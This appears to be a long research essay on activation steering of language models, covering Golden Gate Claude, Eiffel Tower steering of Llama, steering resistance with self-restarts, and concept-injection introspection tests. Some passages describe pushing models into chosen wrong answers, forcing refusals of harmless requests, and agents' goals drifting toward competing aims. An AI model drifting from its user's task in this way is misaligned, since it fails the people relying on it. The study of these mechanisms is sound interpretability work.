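Louapre found it unclear how Anthropic could go to ten times the maximum without breaking Claude. The units may explain part of it. Llama's stream vectors at layer 15 have a length of very roughly 15, so ten times 4.77 would add a vector about three times as long as the stream vector itself. If the bridge feature's natural maximum was much smaller relative to Claude's stream, 10× could have been a much smaller change. For example, if Claude's stream vectors had a length of 100 and the feature's maximum were 5 (both invented numbers), 10× would add a vector half as long as the stream vector, which is about the proportion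 that worked best in Llama. Anthropic hasn't published the lengths, so we can't check this.

Louapre also put a version of the model online, and AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower* shows what it wrote for one user. When asked about its physical form, the model described a "tower-like shape" about 50 metres high. It then said it wasn't there to share its own design, imagined what the user might like "if we were in Paris", and described the Eiffel Tower in the third person as a famous landmark.

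A model that believed it was the Eiffel Tower should have given its height as about 330 metres, and would have had no reason to treat being in Paris as hypothetical. The reply begins as a self-description but within a few sentences reads like a tourist leaflet. This kind of drift is expected if clamping makes the tower salient, because salience doesn't keep the tower in one role.

The effect also appeared in other replies the user received. A request for chat-up lines produced "Are you the Eiffel Tower?" and a line comparing the shape of somebody's hair to the tower. Suggested April Fools pranks included a miniature tower beside a lift and a toy cat hanging from the ceiling. The user noticed that the replies tended towards towers in general, along with lifts, views, climbing and celebrations. Open-ended requests produced the most tower content. Some replies were normal, and others were garbled.

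One reply began as the first kind and ended as the second. When asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model first described its location normally, then claimed that its 75-metre towers were taller than the Eiffel Tower, and ended with an unpunctuated string of words about sunrise and love. A strength that is safe for the first sentence may be too high by the fifth, because the model's own words about towers activate the feature further.

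### A plain instruction works better

In the final evaluation, on 400 new prompts, additive steering at a strength of 8.5 received average grades of 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre also tested the unsteered model with a system prompt that told it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model received 1.55 for fluency, and its overall score was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for the steered model.

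The 0.44 is lower than the three average grades suggest. If every reply had earned exactly the average grades, the harmonic mean would be about 1.0. But Louapre scores replies one at a time, and the lowest score above zero that a reply can get is 1. An average of 0.44 is therefore possible only if at least 56% of the replies scored zero, meaning that they left out the tower, ignored the request or were unreadable. (Louapre later puts such failures at about 20% of prompts, presumably with the improvements he made afterwards.)

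The comparison shows that frequent mention of a concept is very weak evidence of a belief, because the model that mentioned the tower most reliably was following an instruction. Louapre remarks that it seemed to be ticking a box rather than working the tower in naturally. We might learn more about the two models from that difference in manner than from the scores, but he didn't measure it.

A larger model might be easier to steer, which would help explain why Claude stayed fluent. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares feature steering with prompting on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten steering goals and 30 prompts. It concludes that prompting remains more reliable.

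### Clamping, extra features and the dispute with AxBench

Louapre then replaced addition with clamping at the same strength of 8.5. The model mentioned the tower more often, and its grades for fluency and instruction-following did not fall. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalizing repeated words then improved both grades.

The benefit of clamping is slightly puzzling, because a clamp should never push harder than addition at the same strength, and sometimes pushes less. Louapre suggests that clamping may prevent a build-up once the model is writing about the tower, or may counteract "suppressor" features that the network uses to compensate for the disturbance. He proposes looking for these features in replies such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not", but he hasn't confirmed that they exist.

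*AxBench* found the opposite on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, where clamping was less effective than adding. Steering with autoencoder features scored about 0.2 there, against about 0.9 for prompting. Louapre's steering score was higher, at 0.44, but it comes from one hand-picked concept in another model with different autoencoders. Both evaluations rank prompting well ahead of steering, and they differ mainly in how badly steering scored and whether clamping worked better than adding.

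The choice of feature accounts for part of the poor result on Gemma. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to the benchmark with more carefully selected and labelled features and Anthropic's clamping procedure. Their steering came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but did not quite match prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

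Louapre also tried steering several features together. He found 19 that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower, selected the eight that were in the middle layers, and searched for the best combination of strengths. Steering two features, or all eight, gave only a marginal improvement over steering one. Fluency and instruction-following rose a little, but mentions of the tower fell slightly.

This result is only weak evidence against what Templeton and colleagues suspected, that a single feature needs an unnatural strength because the features that usually accompany it are missing. Louapre deliberately excluded features for Paris, for towers in general and for other landmarks, and he suggests that his eight features may all have carried the same information. If so, he repeated the tower feature without adding the ones that usually accompany it.

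### Why the shape of the curve can't decide

Mentions of the tower go from almost none to frequent over a few units of strength. Because this is an average over 50 prompts, it could reflect either a belief switching on or the concept becoming steadily more salient, and so easier to bring up.

Suppose that, for every prompt, the chance of a mention at strength $\alpha$ is

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,8-\alpha}}$$

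The average is then 12% at strength 6, 50% at 8 and 88% at 10. Now suppose instead that each prompt has a sharp threshold, so that the model never mentions the tower below it and always does above it. If 12% of the thresholds lie below 6, half below 8 and 88% below 10, the average curve goes through the same three points. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out the breakdown at high strengths.)

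Running one prompt many times at each strength would separate these two cases. But a sharp threshold wouldn't show that a belief had appeared, because smooth growth in salience can also produce a sudden change in the output. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word will not write "Eiffel" while that word is in second place, but a tiny increase in strength can move it into first place, and then the model writes it every time. A gradual curve wouldn't rule out a belief or a desire either, since both can come in degrees. A person can be 30% confident of something or want it only a little.

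Testing which answers change together would be more informative. If the model forms a belief that it is the Eiffel Tower at strength 7, its answers about its height, builder and ability to travel should all change at around 7. If the tower is merely salient, the answers should change at different strengths, depending on how firmly training supports the usual reply to each question. Louapre's evaluation used general instructions, so it doesn't include this comparison.

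His two trial prompts offer a little evidence, which at first sight favours a self-belief. At strength 8, the model called itself a metal structure but did not mention the tower in its business ideas. A model that falsely believes it is a tower, and is otherwise unchanged, should behave this way. Salience seems to predict the reverse, because a request for business ideas allows a much wider range of answers than a question about identity.

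However, a few answers can be much more likely than the rest even when a prompt allows many, and "e-commerce store" may be a very likely first item in a list of business ideas. "Who are you?" can also be answered with a noun, so the name of an object fits easily. At strength 11, the tower did appear among the business ideas, which a belief about itself would not explain. With so few replies, the order in which the effects appeared could also be due to chance.

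The effect of increasing strength seems to fit a growing disturbance better than a desire to talk about the tower. Grades for mentioning the tower and for following instructions were negatively correlated (−0.28), which might suggest that the model was neglecting its task to talk about the tower. But fluency also fell as mentions rose, and talking about the tower doesn't require writing badly. At higher strengths, the mentions stopped too. A system that wanted to talk about the tower would have reason to avoid output like "E E E E E", whereas a disturbance that grows with strength would damage the task, the grammar and eventually the subject itself.

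### What Anthropic found five months after the demonstration

A year before Louapre's experiment, Anthropic had measured the effect of strength on Claude 3 Sonnet itself. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and politics, at steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, Claude kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at factors between −5 and 5. Outside this range, its accuracy fell sharply.

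If these factors are the same multiples of the natural maximum as in the original paper, the bridge feature at 10× was well outside the range in which Claude kept its abilities. This would support users' complaints that Golden Gate Claude misread their questions. Anthropic also warns that steering the user's words along with the reply may change how the model processes the question.

The appendix has an example of such a failure. In Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024), Claude has to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias is set to three strengths:

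- At 0, Claude offers several endings, some with "he" and some with "she".
- At 5, it writes that "she answered politely" and adds a comment on women in nursing.
- At 12, it greets the user and talks about women in elementary teaching.

At the highest strength, the text no longer includes the sentence or the nurse, only the general subject of women in a profession. It is still mostly grammatical. So at some strengths, Claude wrote fluently about the amplified subject but lost track of the request. Golden Gate Claude's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels may have come from a similar range of strengths.

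Anthropic also found that steering a feature can affect subjects its label doesn't mention. Raising the same gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature may not match the effect of amplifying it. Prompts had similar side effects.

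### Features that respond and features that drive

A feature's name describes the text that activates it, but the effect of clamping the feature depends on the model's later layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad and colleagues, 2025) separates these two roles with two scores. Both use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output stage directly to a feature's direction and lists the words the direction favours most.

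The input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. In Gemma 2, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

Louapre's feature shows how little one can tell from a label. According to Neuronpedia, the words it promotes most directly include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage". These match neither the travel writing that activates the feature nor the Eiffel Tower content it produced, so it would probably score low on both measures, though Louapre didn't compute them. The feature still worked moderately well. A feature in a middle layer can influence the output through the layers above it, which the logit lens skips.

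Input text does provide some useful information. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected features only by how well their activity matched human-labelled texts, the features were "surprisingly causal" of those labels. Unlike Arad and colleagues' input score, their measure is based on how often a feature is active in texts on a topic, regardless of which words it favours. A carefully tested label may therefore predict that a steered reply will be about the Eiffel Tower, but not whether the model will recommend the tower, compare someone's hair to it or claim to be it.

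In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined whether a feature does the same thing in every context. They took features that were active in many different prompts to Gemma 2, removed them one at a time, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would point the same way in every prompt, but they rarely did.

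The researchers distinguish "value-like" features, which are tied to stable information such as which country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which help with operations such as copying the word that followed the current one the last time it appeared. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, because the right word to copy differs from prompt to prompt. The effects of value-like features had more structure but usually varied along several directions.

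A landmark feature is presumably value-like. These results suggest that even such a feature would have related but different effects on a question about identity and a list of business ideas. They may not carry over to clamping, because Hoang and colleagues removed features that were naturally active, while a clamp adds a feature where it wouldn't normally be active, and far more strongly.

### One direction, two ways of talking about oneself

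A feature's effect can also change in kind as its strength changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a feature's label at one typical strength, and that testing other strengths can reveal something the label leaves out. Their examples are relevant here because they concern how models describe themselves.

One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B is most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its natural label is "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature lowered that rate to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, although we would expect it to stay high. (A typical stream vector had a length of about 1,577.) When asked at a strength of 500 whether it was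 sentient, the model wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection".

The researchers had amplified a feature that normally accompanies denials of an inner life, but from that reply alone, we might have said that they had made the model believe it had one. Most replies at this strength were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a test for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

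A Gemma 2 feature with a similar label showed this more clearly. Moderate *suppression* made the model speak as "we" in every reply, up from 5.6%, while 88.9% of the replies remained intact. In both models, the steered direction contributed to more than one way of talking about oneself, but the label described only the one common in ordinary text.

By contrast, mentions of the Eiffel Tower rise and then fall because the text breaks down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the same pattern when they tested a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", where replies at the highest strength were mostly word loops or nonsense. They also found that the usual automatic checks, which look for very short replies and endless repetition of one word, can detect no broken text even when vocabulary variety has dropped to a third of normal. An experimenter who relied on such checks and counted mentions of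 a concept could easily mistake damaged text for successful steering.

As a control, the same researchers pushed the model equally hard in random directions. This reduced the variety of Qwen's vocabulary by about a third, so some of the damage comes from the size of the push alone. But the kind of damage depended on the direction. When they suppressed the features for philosophy, the disclaimers and wonder together, 7 of 72 replies filled up with meaningless codes, and a request for tomato soup produced a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Random pushes of matching size produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 replies. In a smaller trial of random pushes, most of the soup recipes still had a recipe's structure and contained tomato or olive oil.

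## A steered Llama model that returns to the question

The clamped Claude broke off its apple pie recipe with "Whoops, let me start over", which a model determined to discuss the bridge had no reason to do. That was a single exchange, but in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) counted similar restarts in thousands of steered answers and tried to find out what causes them.

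### Pushing an answer off topic

The researchers steered five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Their 38 prompts were "explain how" requests and similar everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or make an omelette. Without steering, all five models answered well, with average scores between 88 and 92 out of 100.

For each trial, the researchers picked a random feature unrelated to the prompt. They excluded the 100 features most active in an ordinary answer to it. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract half of the features, because drift towards something as vague as a conversational style is hard for a model to detect. They then added the feature's direction at a middle layer on every token the model generated.

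The same steering strength may derail answers with one feature and do nothing, or produce gibberish, with another. The researchers therefore set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. Individual scores tended to be either high or very low, so this average reflects a mix of good and derailed answers more than many mediocre ones.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the responses. It divided a response into separate attempts only where the steered model explicitly started again, with words like "Let me try again". It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the prompt and kept out the unrelated concept. Four other judge models regraded 1,000 responses, and the judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt.

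This method misses cases where the model returns to the question without saying so. The researchers also tried a judge for these silent recoveries, but its scores were too high. Responses that it rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery got an average of 3.3 from a human, so the researchers didn't use it for their results.

Anthropic's clamp on Golden Gate Claude acted on the user's words as well as the reply, whereas McKenzie and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated. Llama's later layers could therefore always attend to an unsteered version of the question, which may have made it easier for the model to return to it.

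### Probability and body positions

In their main example, McKenzie and colleagues amplified a feature for lists of human body positions in Llama 3.3 70B and asked the model to explain how to calculate probability. They published most of the reply on their project page. The reply began with the claim that there are several ways to calculate probability, "depending on the position of the body". In the standing method, you lean forward with your arms crossed and your eyes closed and count how often you feel a "ting" or a "zap". The count is supposedly proportional to the probability of the event.

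The model began describing a sitting method, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" It wrote that these methods were not real, apologized, and explained that probability is a branch of mathematics. It then gave actual methods, starting with counting the possible outcomes. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

The second attempt lost marks because it brought in Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes between materials. McKenzie and colleagues treat this as a leftover effect of the steering, which was still on. Most of these researchers work at AE Studio. An AE Studio article, Hodgeson's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (2026), describes the model as "completely ignoring the ongoing distraction" after its restart, but the reference to Snell's law suggests that the steering was still affecting its answer.

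But Snell's law has nothing to do with body positions either. If the model had still wanted to talk about poses, we would expect it to bring up poses. The intrusion looks more like general damage from the steering. Or the direction may have represented something slightly different at layer 33, where the researchers added it because the results were better there. The autoencoder had learned its features from layer 50.

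The first attempt also stays closer to the task than its score of 0 suggests. It lists methods, gives steps for each, and relates the result to the probability of an event. The steering changed the methods, but the model was still explaining how to calculate probability, much as Golden Gate Claude's reply about pretzels was still a recipe.

### How often the model restarted

Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and about half of those restarts (3.8% of all responses) improved the answer. The four smaller models each restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved their answers in under 1%. The researchers can't say whether this difference comes from size, architecture or training.

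The models never restarted an answer in the 7,892 trials without steering, so they don't habitually interrupt themselves on these prompts. But the unsteered answers averaged about 91, which left almost nothing to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the restarts under steering were a response to the steering itself or to the off-topic text it produced.

The 7.4% figure includes answers that never went wrong, so it understates how often a derailed answer led to a restart. The steered Llama's first attempts scored 26.3 on average. If, as a simplification, each had scored either 90 or 0, then 29% would have been on topic. The restarts would amount to about a tenth of the other 71%, so most derailed answers would still have contained no explicit correction.

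Restarts also depended on the strength of the steering. The researchers tested ten strengths, applying each one to every feature, and restarts peaked at 2.7% at a strength slightly below the usual threshold. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetitive text. The type of direction seems to matter less. With 62 directions derived from Wikipedia article titles instead of an autoencoder, the model restarted and improved its answer in 3.6% of 278 responses.

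### Telling the model to watch for drift

The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed it was drifting off topic. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of responses and improved in 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, as before.

The scores for first attempts stayed about the same, though they should have risen if the model could keep the amplified concept out of its answer on request. The instruction seems to have helped only after the concept had appeared in the text. This fits salience well, since a salient concept may come up even when the model has been told to stay on topic.

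The instruction raised the restart rate by about 24 percentage points, so the model could have restarted in many of the cases where it didn't. The lack of a restart in an ordinary steered response is therefore only weak evidence that the model had abandoned the question.

A model can learn to write "Wait, that's not right" more often without getting better at recovering. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which the assistant drifts to an unrelated topic, such as Roman aqueducts, then says it made a mistake and starts again. They trained it only on the correction in each example so that it wouldn't learn to drift. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

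### Off-topic text is enough to cause a restart

To separate the effect of the steering from the effect of the text, the researchers took the openings of off-topic answers that Llama had written under steering, put each one at the start of an unsteered Llama's answer, and let the model continue. Without steering, the model could detect the problem only from the text that appeared to be its own. If restarts depended on detecting the steering, they should have disappeared.

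| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 off-topic characters | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 off-topic characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 off-topic characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 off-topic characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same prompts, no supplied opening | Not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

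The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, and its corrections succeeded about twice as often. Noticing the mistake therefore seems to depend largely on reading the text, and steering seems to hinder it.

The size of the gap is uncertain, though. To get long off-topic openings, the researchers had to select prompts on which the steered model had not corrected itself early. This selection lowers the steered model's rate, which is why it is 2–3% here and 7.4% in the main experiment, but there is no obvious reason for it to lower the unsteered model's rate. The difference in success is easier to interpret, because no steering pushed the unsteered model off topic again after a restart.

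Even the unsteered model, which had no new goal or amplified concept, explicitly restarted in at most 13.5% of cases. If an unsteered model usually leaves a bad opening uncorrected, or returns to the question without saying so, we can't infer much from a steered model doing the same.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models often correct an error when it comes from a user but miss the identical error in their own output. The average rate of this "blind spot" across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding "Wait" raised average accuracy on one set of maths problems to about 80%, more than four times the original figure. The models were able to correct their errors but seldom did so unprompted.

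Detecting the steering would not necessarily have helped Llama either, because a model can evidently detect steering without being able to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. After this training, steering pushed the five models they tested into a chosen wrong answer on factual questions more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training also reduced the models' general abilities, so we can't conclude that detecting steering made them easier to steer.

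### Features that respond to a mismatch

Some part of the network has to detect that an answer doesn't fit its question. To look for it, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled Llama's normal answers to the 38 prompts, so that an explanation of fractions might follow a question about closets. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Since both sets contained the same answers, any difference had to come from how the answers were paired with the questions.

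This search found 26 features. When the researchers set all of them to zero while steering the model, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before. Zeroing random features that were similarly active did not reduce successful restarts, so that drop wasn't just due to tampering with the network.

The researchers call these features "off-topic detectors", but only about half of them were clearly more active on mismatched pairs. On 20 new prompts, successful restarts fell from about 12 responses in 239 to seven or eight when the researchers removed either the features that were more active on mismatches or those that were less active. These counts are too small to tell us much. The main experiment still gives some evidence that Llama compares its answer with the question, and that this comparison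 contributes to restarts. Most restarts still occurred after the removal, so other parts of the network must contribute as well.

### Why the corrected answer stays on topic

After the restart, the steering keeps pushing Llama towards the unrelated concept, but the second attempt still goes better. This may be because language models tend to continue a text the way it began. Once Llama has written a sentence or two about probability, more sentences about probability become likely. If this explanation is right, a lucky start would be enough to produce the improvement, and the model wouldn't need to keep track of its task.

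McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes in which Llama had recovered. They gave the model an on-topic opening of matched length and let it continue under steering. If recent on-topic words explained the recovery, the continuation should have scored as well as the text after a natural correction.

| Condition, with steering on | Average score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
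| Matched on-topic opening supplied | 30.4 |
| Text after a natural correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening helped, but the natural correction helped more. The ratio of the two improvements over the no-opening condition is

$$\frac{54.5-8.7}{30.4-8.7} \approx 2.1$$

The lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* concludes that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain why the model stays on topic.

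This may overstate the case for two reasons. The first is how the episodes were selected. McKenzie and colleagues define steering resistance as a restart that improves the answer. If they chose the 447 episodes by that definition, the text after a natural correction had to score fairly well to be included, while the text after a supplied opening did not. That could explain part of the gap.

The other reason is that the natural correction leaves not only on-topic words in the transcript but also the failed attempt and a statement that it was wrong. After the model has written that its body-position methods "are not real", a third such method would be an odd continuation. The supplied opening had no such retraction before it. A stricter control would give a steered model the failed attempt, an apology written by the researchers, and then the on-topic opening. So the experiment shows that a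 few recent on-topic words don't explain everything, but the rest of the transcript might.

Even if the text explains the recovery, a goal may explain it too. A language model given the same words under the same steering computes the same probabilities for the next word, so it has no separate store where it could keep a goal unaffected by the text and the steering. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that transformers maintain a goal by repeatedly computing it from the context instead of carrying the same encoding forward. If that is right, Llama returns to the question because the question is still in the transcript and the network recomputes the task from it at each token. This is a way of keeping a task, even though it relies entirely on text.

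### A kept task and a possible second goal

When Llama restarts, it abandons several paragraphs and tries another way of answering the same question, as we would expect if it were still working on the user's task. This counts against the idea that steering replaced the task with the goal of talking about body positions, because that goal alone would not explain why the model calls a discussion of body positions a mistake.

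Chat models may well have simply learned to apologize and correct themselves. But if that habit reliably brings the model back to whatever the user asked, it does much of what we would expect from a task the model had retained. The habit would be a stronger objection to the idea of a retained task if the model apologized and then moved on to an unrelated third subject.

A more serious alternative is that some of the resistance has nothing to do with goals. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers passively push disturbed activations back towards regions typical of ordinary text. They compare this to the way a dead trout's body can swim upstream in turbulent water. In Llama 3 8B, they found separate regions for refusing and for complying with a request. Pushing one token's activations into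 the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

Passive correction could explain why some answers never derail, since a small push may not move the activations out of their original region. It could also explain why steered text remains fluent. It doesn't readily explain why a model restarts several paragraphs into an answer. Ordinary text about body positions is just as natural as text about probability, and probability is the right subject only because the user asked about it. A mechanism that only restores natural activations therefore wouldn't favor one subject over the other.

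Because restarts are rare, they give the argument only limited support. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of targets from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. Llama's explicit recoveries are unpredictable and possible only within a narrow range of steering strengths. They show that the model *sometimes* retains its task after its answer has gone off topic. We need other evidence, such as the form of the failed answers, to show that it also retains the task when it doesn't restart.

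Staying on task also doesn't rule out an additional goal. Someone writing a report can keep checking the football score without giving up on the report. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of how agents' goals drift over long interactions, found similar mixtures in language models. When an earlier switch of goals was the only pressure on the models, those that drifted almost always stated a hybrid of the original and the competing goal. Steering could in principle have a similar effect, making the amplified concept a second aim alongside the user's request.

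Salience explains the same answers without a second goal. On this reading, the unrelated concept enters the first attempt because it is easy to bring up, and the model detects the mismatch when it processes its own text, then starts again with the steering still interfering. The restart is also some evidence against a lasting false belief that the question was about body positions, because a model with that belief would have had less to correct. The 38 prompts didn't test for a false belief about the model's own identity, since none of them was about what Llama is.

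A test for a second goal would have to give the steered model a choice in which pursuing the amplified concept meant sacrificing something. Explaining how to fold a sheet offers no such choice. The model loses nothing by mentioning body positions except the quality of its answer, and a salient concept would lower that quality in the same way.

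## What Claude notices about an injected concept, and what it says it intended

The simplest way to look for a second goal in a steered model is to ask it what it is trying to do. Golden Gate Claude sometimes explained itself, for example by saying it had decided to be whimsical, but users had no way to check its explanations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made such answers checkable by putting a known concept into the activations of Claude models and then asking them about their own state, a method he calls concept injection.

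### How to inject a concept and ask about it

Lindsey did not use a sparse autoencoder to find his directions. To get one for dust, he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{dust}} = \mathbf{a}(\text{dust}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u}\mathbf{a}(u)$$

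Here $\mathbf{a}(u)$ is the recorded vector for the word $u$. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves what is specific to a model about to talk about dust. The bridge feature, by contrast, gets its label from texts that mention the bridge.

Each trial then went as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
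2. It then asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
3. From the line break before the question onwards, the researcher adds a multiple of the concept's vector to every token, including those of the reply.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply.

Lindsey used 50 words, among them "poetry", "volcanoes" and "amphitheaters". He tried layers spread evenly through each network and multiples of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. (These multiples aren't comparable with the 10× of the bridge experiment, which refers to a feature's natural maximum.)

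In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a reply succeeded only if it was coherent, said yes, identified the right concept, and claimed to notice something before mentioning that concept. The grading instructions counted a reply that denied having any thoughts as incoherent.

### One success in five

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models Anthropic had released claimed to detect one.

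The 20% comes from the best setting, so it is probably a little too high, and with 50 trials its standard error is about six percentage points. Still, a model that almost never answers yes without an injection wouldn't get ten successes in 50 by luck. Lindsey also tested Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Anthropic turned into Golden Gate Claude. Some models besides the two Opus models also succeeded, at lower rates, and among them more capable models weren't reliably better.

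Opus 4.1 noticed injected concepts only at moderate strengths. When the injection was too weak, it usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a concept but mentioned it anyway. When "ocean" was injected, for example, it said, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model lost track of the question. With "dust", it described a faint speck as if it could see one, and with "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

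Lindsey describes the vegetable reply as a loss of the model's sense of identity. He adds that at these strengths the injected concept consumes the model instead of becoming something it is aware of. Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge may be another example. If so, the model made the claim because the concept was strong enough to disrupt how it ordinarily describes itself, and we needn't suppose that it had concluded anything about what it is.

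### Why the order of the words matters

In one trial, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then started to describe its typical state, wrote "amphitheaters", and continued with "wait, that's odd" before reporting an injected thought about amphitheaters. The grader had to count such replies as failures, because the model had already written the word and could have worked out that something was wrong by reading its own text, as a user could.

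Lindsey requires a self-report to have an internal cause, one that doesn't pass through what the model has already written. Anthropic draws the contrast with Golden Gate Claude on this point. The steered Llama that broke off its answer about body positions doesn't meet the requirement either, because its restarts depended largely on the off-topic text it had already written.

Even a model's first answer may not show that it is aware of an injected concept. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that fits the question, then finish with "love" because the stimulation makes that word more likely. Lindsey gives this as an example of what he does not count as awareness. The slot explanation of Claude's claim to be the bridge has the same structure.

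Lindsey's yes-or-no question is meant to avoid this problem. A vector for dust makes the word "dust" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely. To check whether injections make models say yes to everything, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise.

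One of those 20 questions was "Do you have a physical form?" This is close to the question that led the clamped Claude to call itself a bridge, although Anthropic's wording assumed it had a physical form. Lindsey doesn't report the answers to this question separately. But if injecting the concept of an object regularly made Opus 4.1 believe it was that object, we would expect some extra yes answers here.

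Another objection is that the injected concept gives the model an urge to talk about it, and the model claims to detect a thought so that it can. This would be a small piece of means-end behavior, and so a sign of a desire. Lindsey tested the objection by also telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up a concept such as dust without claiming to detect anything, yet it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. The claim therefore doesn't seem to be a pretext for talking about the concept.

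### The network has to stop saying no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open model Gemma 3 27B comes to say yes when asked whether it notices an injected concept. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found two groups of features that affect this answer.

One group of features, the "gates", is most active when there is no injection and pushes the model towards its default answer, no. The other group, the "evidence carriers", contains hundreds of thousands of features, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the stream moves further in some particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can say yes.

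To test this, the researchers reset the leading gates to their values without an injection but left the injection in place. The share of replies in which the model claimed to detect an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' low values from a run with an injection into a run without one, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

Naming the concept depends on different mechanisms from detecting the injection. The researchers started the model's reply with "The thought is about" and let it finish. Resetting the gates reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections at middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards the late layers, where an added direction has a short path to the output.

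The default no comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot:

| Gemma 3 27B | Claims detection with an injection | Claims detection without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After chat training, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before chat training, the model's answers gave no indication of whether a concept had been injected. Another open model, OLMo, gained the ability to detect injections during a training stage that compares better and worse answers to the same prompt. The last row concerns a direction in the residual stream that makes models refuse requests. The researchers suspected that models also learn to deny having inner states, and that this keeps them from reporting some of the injections they detect.

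Claude's usual statement that it has no physical form may be a similar trained denial. If a strong clamp weakens such denials, that would help explain why the clamped Claude accepted that it had a form. Nobody has tested this explanation for the bridge feature, and at moderate strength, Lindsey's 20 questions are evidence against it.

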